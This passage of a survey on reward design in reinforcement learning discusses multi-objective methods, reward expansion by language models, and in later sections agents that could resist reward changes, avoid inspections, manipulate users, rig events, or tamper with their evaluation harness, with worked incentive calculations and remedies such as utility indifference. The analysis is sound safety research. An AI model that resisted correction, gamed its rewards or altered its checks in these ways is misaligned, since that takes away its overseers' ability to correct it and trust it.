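The results support the idea that an agent can prepare for objectives nobody has chosen yet, but both games are tiny and the agent probably explored most of each one. Azmani and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on such coverage, and they have not tested it on continuous control tasks such as robotics. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that uses rewards with various weights to direct exploration towards the objectives of interest, which makes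 it less open to objectives not yet chosen.

An agent that needs no retraining may still need new experience. In Deep Sea Treasure, evaluating 121 sets of weights for 20 episodes each takes 2,420 episodes, besides the trial runs for choosing the candidates. This is easy in a simulator, but a delivery robot that had to compare policies on real flooded streets could ruin its motor before it finished.

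### The price of a long list

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, calculate how much an agent has to explore before it can serve any weights that somebody might later choose. They give the example of a self-driving car whose future passengers may want a smooth ride or fast acceleration. The car has to learn before it knows who will get in. For their algorithm, the number of practice episodes grows in proportion to

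min(d, S) × H³SA / ε²

Here d is the number of objectives, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the permitted error in the final score. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the required number of episodes grows rather than the actual number. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than the same expression with H² in place of H³.

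Going from 2 objectives to 20 therefore multiplies the required exploration by ten, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. Once there are as many objectives as states, further objectives add nothing to the bound. This is reassuring for a designer who wants many dormant components, because the required exploration grows no faster than the number of objectives. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows in advance how much each action in each state contributes to every objective. It also assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, so it, for example, covers a change in what passengers want but not a flood that changes how the streets work.

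The theorem also counts only the experience the agent needs while exploring, after which it can work out a policy for whichever weights it receives. Methods that train one network for all weights must practise with many combinations beforehand, and as objectives are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the experience the theorem counts. If the weights add up to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for 2 objectives, 286 for 4 and about 3.3 million for 16. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most standard tests have only two to four objectives, so it is unclear how well existing methods cope with more.

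Park and Sung address this by merging objectives that tend to vary together. Their method replaces the original rewards with fewer weighted averages and adjusts the weights during training so that a second network can reconstruct the original rewards as accurately as possible. Every average must give every original objective a positive weight. Park and Sung prove that, under this condition, a policy that is best for some weighting of the averages is also on the Pareto front of the original objectives.

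They tested the method on a simulated crossroads with 16 lanes, where each objective was to reduce the waiting time in one lane, and merged the 16 objectives into 4. They measured success by hypervolume, the volume of results that the agent's policies match or exceed, measured from a fixed poor result. Merging made the hypervolume about 38 times as large. The improvement is less dramatic than it sounds, because making each side of a 16-dimensional box 26 per cent longer increases its volume by about the same factor. In a moon-landing game, merging 5 objectives into 3 increased the hypervolume about eightfold, equivalent to making each side of a 5-dimensional box 53 per cent longer.

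Merging is risky for dormant components. A component that has been zero throughout training is trivial to reconstruct, so giving it a substantial weight in any average does not improve the reconstruction. Suppose the method merges parcels, energy and water into two averages with weights (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.30, 0.69, 0.01). No matter how the designer balances the two averages after a flood, water will have a weight of 0.01, so the designer could no longer tell the robot to avoid water at the expense of parcels. A component meant for emergencies should therefore be kept out of the merger, although this gives up part of the saving.

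### When the environment changes too

Even an agent that has learned every objective may fail in a different environment. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight multi-objective algorithms on six families of tasks, though not every algorithm suited every task. During training, they changed features such as friction or the layout after each episode. They scored each agent's hypervolume against the best known for each test environment, with 1 as a perfect score.

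| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Moon lander | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

Agents scored close to zero on a Mario stage that Teoh and colleagues left out of training, although it looked much like others the agents had practised on. In the lava grid, an agent trained on many layouts wandered at random in a room where a specialist took the best route. The algorithms were not designed to generalise in this way, so better ones may narrow the gap. But these agents had all their objectives from the start, and the objectives were active during training, which is more preparation than an agent usually gets for a dormant component.

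The hopping robot experiment provides some support for training on a vector of rewards even when the designer cares about only one reward function. Teoh and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on the task's standard reward, a fixed sum of forward speed, a term for the effort of moving and a bonus for not falling. Several multi-objective agents, trained on separate objectives that included the height of the robot's torso, scored higher on that sum in six test environments. The best policy on normal ground gave a large weight to speed and leaned forward, while the best policy on a slippery floor gave more weight to height and kept the robot upright. The ordinary agent had learned only one way of moving and fell in the harder conditions.

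For each test environment, Teoh and colleagues scored all of the multi-objective agent's policies and then picked the best one. They gave the ordinary agent the same number of attempts, but those attempts repeated one way of moving, so there was less variety to choose from. A robot on a slippery floor for the first time would still have to find out which of its policies worked there, and it might fall several times first.

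## Adding objectives later instead of listing them in advance

Bailey proposes expansion as an alternative to dormant components. It adds a component to the reward function when a need for it appears, but he did not build it. Anyone who builds it has to decide how to detect the need, who or what writes the new component, and how to keep the agent from losing its old objectives while it learns the new one.

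### Keeping old objectives while learning new ones

A neural network that learns a new task often overwrites what it knew about earlier ones, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers this problem for agents whose list of objectives changes.

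The agent works through a sequence of tasks. It receives rewards only for the current task's objectives, but it is tested on every objective it has encountered so far. An objective can lose its reward signal for mundane reasons. For example, the sensor that detects whether a self-driving car is in the middle lane may break, while some passengers still want the car to stay there. Users supply the new objectives and the agent knows when the task has changed, so the system doesn't have to detect when a new objective is needed.

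The method, CORE3, protects old objectives with a reward model, a network that learns to predict each objective's reward from the current state and action. When an objective's reward signal disappears, the model's prediction replaces it. Suppose the delivery robot's parcel counter has failed and the designer has just added a water component. At each step, the robot gets a real reading for water and an estimate for parcels, and it trains on both. Li and colleagues call this rehearsal. The robot doesn't have to store its old trips, because the reward model can estimate the parcel reward on new ones.

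The network that predicts long-run reward has a shared body and a separate output, or head, for each objective. A new objective gets a new head, and the body keeps general knowledge such as how to control the robot's joints.

If the reward model's error on any objective never exceeds δ, the resulting policy scores at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best one. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step could lower the score by up to 2 points. But δ must bound the error in every situation, including ones the robot has never been in. A model that learned about parcels on dry streets might be wrong about deliveries in a flood, and with the parcel counter broken, no signal would correct the error.

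Li and colleagues tested CORE3 on the fruit tree with six nutrients, a grid with five goals, and two simulated robots, an ant and a hopper. The robots' objectives included saving energy and moving in different directions. Each test was a sequence of five tasks with two objectives each. The table gives the hypervolume over all the objectives, averaged over five runs and scaled so that CORE3 without rehearsal scores 1. CLEAR is an older method that stores past experience and trains on it again. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

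| Test | No rehearsal | EWC | CLEAR | CORE3 | CORE3 with the true old rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.00 | 2.26 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.03 | 8.23 | 7.84 |

The paper reports that CORE3 outperforms CLEAR, the best rival, by 171 per cent, but that figure is the difference between their average improvements, 293 and 122 per cent. CORE3's average performance is about 77 per cent higher than CLEAR's, and most of that gap comes from the hopper test. On the other three tests together, it is about 10 per cent higher, and on the grid and ant tests the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

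The evidence for rehearsal itself is stronger. As the agent learned later tasks, its performance on earlier ones fell by 12 to 44 per cent on average without rehearsal. With rehearsal, it rose slightly in three of the tests and fell by 17 per cent in the grid.

An objective added later can also benefit from what the agent already knows. In one ant task, the robot had to learn a new direction of movement alongside a familiar one. CORE3 started the task with better results than an agent trained from scratch achieved by the end. But walking in a new direction uses much the same skills as walking in an old one, whereas avoiding floodwater may have less in common with delivering parcels.

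### New preferences over the same objectives

Sometimes the list of objectives is complete and only the user's preferences change. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter who puts comfort first and speed second until an emergency reverses the order. A weighted sum can't express "comfort first", so the paper uses a utility function, which gives every combination of results a score between 0 and 1. The agent has a single network of fixed size and trains on one utility function after another without knowing which will come next.

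Their method turns each utility function into a mask over the network's weights. It cuts the range of each objective into equal slices, which divides the possible results into cells, and averages the utility within each cell. Two objectives with three slices each give nine averages. Each average multiplies one weight in a layer, and any weights left over keep their full value. If a commuter places no value on uncomfortable rides, the low-comfort cells average to zero and switch off the corresponding weights. Similar preferences therefore use similar parts of the network, and what the agent learns for one carries over to the other.

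In a grid with four rooms, the agents trained on 20 utility functions in turn. Deschamps and colleagues then measured average utility on 100 other functions drawn the same way. The masked agent scored 0.77, the best rival 0.64 and the unmodified agent 0.51. The masked agent's lead was smaller in the minecart game, where it scored 0.87 and the best rival scored 0.84.

The method failed in the fruit tree environment. Every agent settled on a solution to the first utility function and kept it. The masked agent scored 0.27, the same as the unmodified one. An agent with EWC scored 0.38, apparently because EWC helped it explore a little more at the start. The usual measure of forgetting was zero for most of these agents, which would normally be a good result, but they had learned nothing new that could overwrite the old solution. Anyone testing expansion should therefore check that the agent has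 learned the new objective before counting its memory of the old ones as a success.

Soft masking is closer to the dormant design than to expansion. The list of objectives is fixed, and an objective that the current utility function ignores stays dormant until a new function uses it. The method also works poorly when the list grows. A layer of 64 by 64 weights has room for 4,096 cells, which allows four slices per objective when there are six objectives. Adding a seventh would reduce this to three slices and change which cell each weight belongs to, so much of what the network had learned would no longer match the mask. With thirteen objectives, each would have only one slice, and the mask could not show which objective mattered.

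### A language model that repairs the reward

In both of these methods, people choose the agent's objectives. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make part of that choice. The method trains language models to write and to play characters in a story. These tasks have no answer key, so a second language model scores each response against a list of criteria called a rubric.

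A rubric that works well at first can fail later because the model being trained adapts to it. The model may find shortcuts that earn high scores, or produce kinds of responses the rubric doesn't cover. Its responses may also all get nearly the same score, which leaves the model little to learn from.

A new criterion doesn't always solve this. Li and colleagues scored 20 responses that used invented statistics or sources to sound authoritative. The responses averaged 0.71 out of 1 with a judge that rated each criterion on a scale, 0.96 with a checklist, and 0.42 with a scorer that deducted points for specific flaws. EvoRS can therefore change how the scoring works as well as what it covers. It stores the reward as a graph where some nodes score a response and others combine the scores.

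Every five training steps, a designer model (GPT-5.4) examines recent responses and their scores. If it finds a problem, it proposes several repairs, each of which adds, changes or removes part of the reward graph. Software rejects graphs that are malformed or too large. The system then scores the same recent responses with the current reward and the remaining candidates. To be eligible, a candidate must leave enough spread between scores and must not noticeably worsen any of six reliability measures. The current reward stays in place unless an eligible candidate is clearly better. The designer has instructions to leave the main task objective alone unless the evidence justifies a larger change.

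At step 25 of one writing run, the designer noticed that responses to the same request were getting similar scores and that some looked like filled-in templates. The designer then tightened three of the six criteria to penalise placeholders and unsupported detail. On 48 recent responses, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.067 to 0.073.

The main experiments trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for 120 steps, which gave the designer about 24 chances to intervene. Three other language models scored the quality of the results out of 100. A separate audit counted shortcuts per response for writing and per turn for roleplay.

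| Reward during training | Writing quality | Writing shortcuts | Roleplay quality | Roleplay shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |
| EvoRS's final reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 | 7.2% |

EvoRS did substantially better than the request-specific rubric in roleplay, winning 145 of 194 matched conversations. Its lead in writing was slight, with 502 wins and 463 losses. The error estimates come from resampling the test items, so they don't measure how much the results would change with a second training run.

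The researchers fixed the audit's categories in advance, based on the untrained model's responses, and hid them from the designer. Hiding the categories kept the designer from tailoring the reward to the audit, but because they were fixed, the audit would miss any new kind of shortcut that appeared during training.

In the last row of the table, the model had the complete final reward from the first step, as if someone had foreseen everything the designer would add. It did worse than under the changing reward, and in roleplay it did no better than with no training. Li and colleagues conclude that even a comprehensive reward has to evolve. But every component in this test was active from the beginning. If a dormant version had switched on the same components in the same order as EvoRS, the model would have received the same rewards. The result therefore shows that timing matters, but it doesn't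 settle whether the components have to be new.

### Rewards with no task behind them

EvoRS has a task, even if quality is hard to measure. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, uses language models to invent objectives without any task. Each member of a population is a short reward program and a policy trained on it. One language model, the Planner, reviews the whole population, picks parents and describes what the next rewards should encourage. A second, the Mutator, turns each description into code.

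To decide which members survive, the system scores every policy under every reward. A member stays only if its policy is the best in the population at its own reward and also beats random behaviour. Suppose policy A scores 7 on reward B, while policy B scores 6. Reward B is then removed along with its policy, even if the reward described something useful. In one run, a policy that was good at several card games displaced some specialists in this way, and the population narrowed until the Planner and Mutator produced new kinds of game.

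The four environments were a sandbox with playing cards, a pole balanced on a cart, and two running or hopping robots. None had a built-in goal. With one robot, a simulated two-legged "cheetah", the population produced galloping backwards, crawling and jumping on the spot. Bolouri and colleagues measured diversity by how differently the policies scored across the population's rewards. Diversity in the final populations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 when the Mutator worked without a Planner and 0.16 when it wrote each reward independently. However, these figures aren't directly comparable because each method was scored on its own rewards.

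Bolouri and colleagues made a fairer comparison on ten card tasks that they had chosen before evolution began and did not use during it. They picked 15 surviving policies at random, froze them, and trained a selector to choose which policy should act at each step. They compared this combined agent with one trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes, counting ties as half a win.

| Training episodes for the selector | Win rate with Habitats policies | Win rate without the Planner |
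|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 47% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 53% |
| 20,000 | 62% | 57% |

With half the training, the selector did somewhat better than the agent trained from scratch. The Planner gave no advantage at 5,000 episodes and a modest one after that. The selector never mastered one task, building a full house. It averaged 8.0 on that task after 20,000 episodes, against 10 for the agent trained from scratch. The selector can only take actions that one of its 15 policies would take, so it can't easily compensate for a skill that all of them lack.

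The ten tasks were unseen, but not very different from the rewards that evolution had produced. Both included sorting cards in ascending order and making "sandwich" patterns. The comparison also leaves out the training done during evolution. Training the library's 15 policies takes 300,000 episodes, and each new task saves 10,000, so the library would have to be used for 30 tasks to offset that training, and for more if the policies that evolution discarded are counted.

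Samuel Gershman's *Subjective Functions* (2025) is a theoretical proposal that takes the idea of self-made objectives further. Gershman asks how people come up with new goals and whether machines could do the same. A subjective function is a higher-level objective that an agent uses to choose its goals, and it depends on features of the agent rather than on an outside task. His main example is expected prediction error, the gap the agent expects between what it predicts and what it gets. A delivery robot using this function might set goals involving a flooded street because its predictions there are poor, even though nobody had listed water among its objectives. It might equally set goals involving a fountain, and a broken motor would matter only if it changed the expected prediction error.

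### Changed worlds and faulty rewards

None of these systems revises its reward because the environment has changed. CORE3 revises its reward when users want something new or a sensor fails, and soft masking does so when the user's preferences change. EvoRS changes its reward when the model finds weaknesses in it, while Habitats creates new rewards for variety and keeps the environment's rules fixed. Bailey's Ents are still the closest test of a reward that responds to something new in the environment.

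Which evidence is useful depends on why the reward is being changed. When a reward is faulty, the agent's own outputs contain the evidence, and a designer can check a repair by scoring those outputs again. Rescoring helps less when the environment has changed, as in a flood. It would confirm that a new water penalty lowers the score of a wet trip, but not that water damages the motor. An expansion mechanism needs repair bills or similar evidence to show that, just as a dormant component does.

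### Expansion against dormant components

Expansion can be faster than the dormant design. Suppose a designer model reviews the delivery robot's records every five trips, and the street floods just after a review. The robot makes five wet trips and touches water ten times before the next review, when the designer model can add a penalty of −5 all at once. The dormant coefficient that fell by 0.1 after each damaging trip needed six trips and twelve contacts. With a review every 50 trips, the robot would touch water 100 times. The delay depends mostly on how often the records are reviewed under expansion, and on the size of the steps under the dormant design.

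The policy also has to adapt to the new objective, which is easier if the component was dormant than if it was added later. A robot that has been counting water contacts in ordinary puddles can have already learned which routes are wet, as with successor features, while a newly written component has no earlier counts to learn from. Even the Habitats selector, with 15 trained policies to draw on, needed about 5,000 episodes to come close to an agent trained from scratch for 20,000.

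Adding objectives later requires less foresight than listing them in advance about what to reward or penalise, but just as much about what the system must be able to measure. The Mutator in Habitats can reward only what the environment's code reports, such as the cheetah's speed or the angle of its body. Language models are a partial exception. The judge in EvoRS reads the whole response, so a written criterion such as "penalise invented statistics" provides both the measurement and the penalty. A robot might be able to add measurements in a similar way by using a model that examines its camera images, though neither paper tests this.

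A list written in advance is easier to oversee. A person can read every dormant component before the agent starts and set limits on its coefficient, as Bailey did with his range of −1 to 1. Under EvoRS, the reward can change about two dozen times in a day of training without anyone approving it, although the system keeps a record and restricts the kinds of edit. Bolouri and colleagues recommend human approval before any real-world use, and a reliable way to halt the system and undo changes. The robot would have to stay out of the water or stop working while it waited for approval.

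A standard for judging new components is the hardest thing to supply. CORE3 avoids the problem because it accepts whatever the users ask for. EvoRS relies on its main task objective, its reliability checks and the designer's judgement, all of which people chose beforehand. In Habitats, a reward meets the standard if a policy can learn it and no other policy does better on it. By that standard, a reward for driving into floodwater is as good as one for avoiding it, as long as some robot specialises in it. RULE uses the number of offspring as its standard, which suits a simulated species better than a delivery company.

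Expansion therefore still requires foresight. The designer no longer has to think of water, but still has to say in advance what would make a water component worth adding. "Keep repair costs low" might be enough for the delivery robot. But with a standard that broad, an automatic designer could also cut repair costs by adding a reward for staying in the depot, and someone would have to notice the problem.

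## When the agent can influence whether a reward switches on

Dormant components and expansion both respond to changes in the environment, but an agent can sometimes cause or prevent those changes. A warehouse robot could start a fire, and a delivery robot could avoid the inspections that lower its water coefficient. An agent has a reason to activate a component if it expects more reward once the component is active, and to prevent activation if it expects less.

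### Lighting fires to put them out

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot adds a component that gives 10 points for each fire the robot puts out. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot can light a fire, which costs 1 point in energy, and put it out one step later:

−1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

Leaving the building alone earns 0, so the robot gains 8 by lighting the fire. If it does this every two steps forever, it gains about 42 in total. The gain disappears if the reward for putting out a fire is below about 1.1, but then the robot would ignore any real fire that took more energy than that to put out.

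The designer could also subtract 9 points for lighting a fire, which would turn the gain of 8 into a loss of about 1. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to patches of this kind because the agent still benefits from the outcome and so has a reason to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover. For example, the robot could leave oily rags beside a heater and wait for them to catch fire. Soares and colleagues argue that a good design would give the agent no such incentive.

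A cost for the fire itself comes closer to that. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for every step on which a fire burns, whatever started it. Lighting a fire and putting it out one step later now gives

−1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8

If a fire starts by accident, putting it out at once limits the loss to 2 points. Letting it burn forever loses 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the robot gains 18 by putting it out. It also has a reason to clear away the rags. Under the reward for putting out fires, clearing away the rags would have removed a chance to earn 10 points.

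As with a reward machine, the robot could cover the fire detector instead of putting out the fire. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls this tampering with a reward function's input and distinguishes it from tampering with the function itself.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent towards its goal, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how to do this without creating a profitable loop like the one with the fires. The designer gives every state a number Φ (capital phi), called its potential, and adds this reward at each step:

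F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let Φ be −10 when the building is on fire and 0 when it is not. On an ordinary day F is 0. Lighting a fire gives 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, and putting it out gives 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10. With the energy cost, the total is

−1 − 9 + 0.9 × 10 = −1

The shaping rewards cancel, and only the cost of lighting the fire remains. They cancel in the same way over any sequence of states, because each step's γΦ(next state) offsets the −Φ(current state) of the step after it. Over an unlimited run, the only term left is −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward, except one that rescales the original reward, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

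But the cancellation also removes any lasting reason to put fires out. While a fire burns, the robot receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step. If the fire burns forever, this adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as the robot gets for putting it out immediately. If putting it out takes any energy, the best policy is to let it burn.

A learning robot might still put out fires at first. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A robot that initially overestimates the reward for putting out fires will put out some, but experience gradually corrects the estimate.

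A simpler rule gives −10 for each new fire and +10 for each fire that goes out, with no discount factor in the formula. The table compares it with the other three and omits the energy needed to put out a fire.

| Fire component | Light a fire, then put it out | Put out an accidental fire at once | Let an accidental fire burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for putting out a fire | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| −2 for each step a fire burns | −2.8 | −2 | −20 |
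| Potential-based shaping | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| −10 for a new fire, 10 when it goes out | −2 | 10 | 0 |

Under the last rule, the agent loses reward by lighting fires but still gains 10 by putting out an accidental one. The rule equals the potential-based reward plus a penalty of 1 for each step that ends with a fire still burning, and that penalty gives the agent a lasting reason to act.

Bailey similarly bases the coin reward on the net change in how many coins an Ent holds. An Ent that drops a coin and picks it up again one step later gets −0.3 + 0.99 × 0.3 = −0.003, so it cannot gain reward by collecting the same coin repeatedly. The rule does not prevent repeated gains in the currencies that stand for services and skills. The giver keeps what it gives, so two Ents could in principle keep raising each other's holdings.

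### Rewarding the response without rewarding the event

The fire example is one of a wider class of problems in which a reward depends on an event the agent can influence. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the attendees are adults, and a person's appearance matches their age group two-thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for ID. Humans check 1 per cent of people, and the robot loses 1 point if they find that it made a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to anyone else.

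Each reward produces sensible behaviour on its own. With both, the robot averages about 0.50 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. It therefore gives everyone a wristband, including teenagers, so that it can serve them later.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's choices can change its probability. One of their remedies replaces the riggable event with a hypothetical one. The reward for a drink then depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The answer depends on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change, so extra wristbands no longer increase the reward.

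The designer could multiply the 10 points for putting out a fire by the probability that the fire would have broken out if the robot had stayed in its charging bay. If that probability is 1 per cent for a fire the robot lit, lighting it and putting it out gives −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.91. The robot still earns close to 10 points for putting out an accidental fire. Unlike shaping, this gives the robot a lasting reason to put out accidental fires, but the robot has to work out what would have happened in its absence. It still has no reason to prevent an accidental fire, since doing so would lose it the 10 points.

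### An agent that can foresee a new coefficient

An agent may also be able to influence the coefficient. Suppose the delivery robot's low street is flooded and its water coefficient is still 0. It has time for five more trips, a short enough future that discounting doesn't matter. If the coefficient stays at 0, the robot makes five wet trips at 2 points each, for a total of 10. If it goes to the workshop, a mechanic will find water damage and set the coefficient to −5. The visit takes as long as one trip, and the robot then makes four dry trips at 1 point each, for a total of 4.

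A robot that can plan this far ahead would give up as much as 6 points to avoid the workshop. Telling it that the designer wants the change would not alter this, because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent can know its designers intended a different goal and still have a reason to keep the one it has.

The incentive reverses if the agent expects more reward after the change. Suppose the robot has a 50 per cent chance of a call to the workshop, and can give up 0.5 points to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. It expects 10 points without the change.

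| Expected reward after the change | Chance stays at 50% | Robot lowers it to 10% | Robot raises it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 13 | 10.1 | 14.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. If the reward after shutdown is too low, the agent will give up other reward to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will give up other reward to get it pressed. An agent that cannot press the button itself might do harm so that people press it. A delivery robot that expected 16 points after the change might likewise damage its own motor to get called in.

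The last row of the table assumes that the robot counts future rewards under whatever reward function it will have then. An agent can instead judge the whole future by its present reward function, which gives it no reason to want a more generous function for its own sake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that an agent of this kind can safely have the ability to modify itself, while one that counts rewards under its future function is dangerous. But judging this way doesn't make the robot accept the workshop. Under its old function, four dry trips are still worth only 4 points, so it would still give up as many as 6 points to avoid the change.

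*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same dilemma for an AI system that serves a person whose preferences can change. In one example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. At first Bob rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the system uses Bob's current rating at each step, it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it has a reason to change him. If it uses only his initial rating, it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, using his initial rating means it shows him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

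They compare eight possible objectives, including these two, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. A dormant component faces the lock-in problem in particular, because its initial coefficient of zero is only a placeholder, and a robot that protected that zero would defeat the component's purpose.

### Compensating the agent for the change

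In the middle row of the table, the robot expects 10 points with or without the change, so it has no reason to influence whether the change happens. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed creating this balance on purpose. His example is an AI that people can destroy with explosives if it turns against them. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, but not if it valued being destroyed and surviving equally.

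Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the idea to a change of reward function. Let R be the old function and R′ the new one. Immediately after the change, the agent receives a single corrective reward:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could expect to earn from then on under the old function, and V(R′) is what it does expect to earn under the new one. For the delivery robot, C = 10 − 4 = 6. If p is the probability of the change, the robot's expected total is

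p × (4 + 6) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10

The probability cancels out, so the robot gains nothing by raising or lowering it. If the new function yielded 16 points, the correction would be −6.

The correction doesn't distort later behaviour, because by then the robot has already received it and can only get more reward by doing well under the new function. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally under R until the change and under R′ afterwards. In the concert example, the designer can switch the robot from the door reward to the bar reward between the two jobs. The correction cancels any reward the robot would gain at the bar by handing out extra wristbands at the door, so it gives wristbands only to people who look adult.

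The designer does not have to understand why the old reward function gives the scores it does. This could be useful for a reward function with hundreds of components, as long as someone can calculate the two expected totals.

### Assumptions and costs

The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions, that the run has a fixed length and that the change comes at a fixed time. If the agent's beliefs are wrong, the designer has to calculate the correction from those beliefs. Suppose the robot wrongly expects 12 points under the old function, while the designer correctly calculates 10 and sets the correction at 6. The robot then expects 4 + 6 = 10 points after the change and 12 without it, so it would still sacrifice up to 2 points to avoid the workshop.

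A dormant coefficient that changes gradually is harder to handle. In the earlier flood example, the rule lowered the coefficient by 0.1 after each damaging trip, so the robot would need a new correction every time. The timing of the changes would also depend on the robot's choice of route, and the proof does not cover that case.

Indifference makes the agent ignore useful information about the change. Suppose the delivery robot could give up 0.5 points to get a map of dry streets that would raise its expected reward after the change from 4 to 7. The correction would fall from 6 to 3, so the robot's total would be 9.5 with the map and 10 without it, and it would not get the map. This conflicts with a main reason for specifying a component early, which is to let the agent learn about it before it switches on.

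An indifferent agent doesn't help with the change either. If the workshop's damage sensor came loose, the robot would have no reason to repair it or tell anyone. Soares and colleagues want an agent that repairs such faults or at least reports them, and Armstrong and O'Rourke present active help as a goal for later research.

The correction is also fragile, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′). Subtracting 1 per cent less would make the robot's correction 10 − 0.99 × 4 = 6.04, leaving it 0.04 better off with the change. This gives the robot a small reason to keep the correction, but also makes it slightly prefer the change. Armstrong had already warned that a self-improving AI might find ways to undermine its indifference, which would take great care to maintain.

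### Learners that never represent the change

Both the resistance and the compensation assume an agent that can predict a change of reward and compare the futures with and without it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive doesn't affect behaviour if it never enters the agent's decision problem.

Bailey's Ents could not plan around a change in their coefficients, because their policy does not take the coefficients as input and the coefficients change only between generations. Bailey's check found no reward hacking, but this is therefore weak evidence about agents that can foresee such a change. The Ents also could not cause new coins and vitamins to appear, because these arrived on a fixed schedule.

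A learner doesn't need foresight to exploit the reward for putting out fires. If it accidentally lights a fire and puts it out, it receives the 10 points, and training makes both actions more likely.

Learning can also produce something like resistance to correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, when someone overrides an agent's choice while the reward stays the same. Suppose the agent's best next action is worth 10, but the override forces one worth 4. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values the step before the override at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it uses the value of the best action. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken and gets 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An agent trained with Sarsa can therefore learn to avoid places where people override it, even though it has no concept of an override. Adding 5.4 to the Sarsa value removes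 the difference.

An agent that observes its own reward coefficients and trains through many changes in them is more likely than the Ents to learn to influence those changes. If its actions affect the coefficients, it can learn which actions lead to values that bring more reward, using the same inputs that let it adapt quickly when a component is activated.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a theoretical study of networks that learn to care for others and preserve that care, tries to remove the incentive to tamper during training. Its guarantee holds only if the network's decisions depend on a description of the roles in a situation, such as who needs help, and only if it covers every role the network will meet. Whether a large model forms such a description internally is an open question.

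Agents that rewrite their own software can influence their rewards more directly. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines changes that such agents make to their harness, the code that runs and evaluates them. Earlier studies had found agents disabling checks, leaking answers and falsifying measurements within single tasks. Later versions of a self-improving agent inherit the altered code, so the damage can build up. Ents also inherit changes to their rewards, but they cannot edit the rule that makes those changes.
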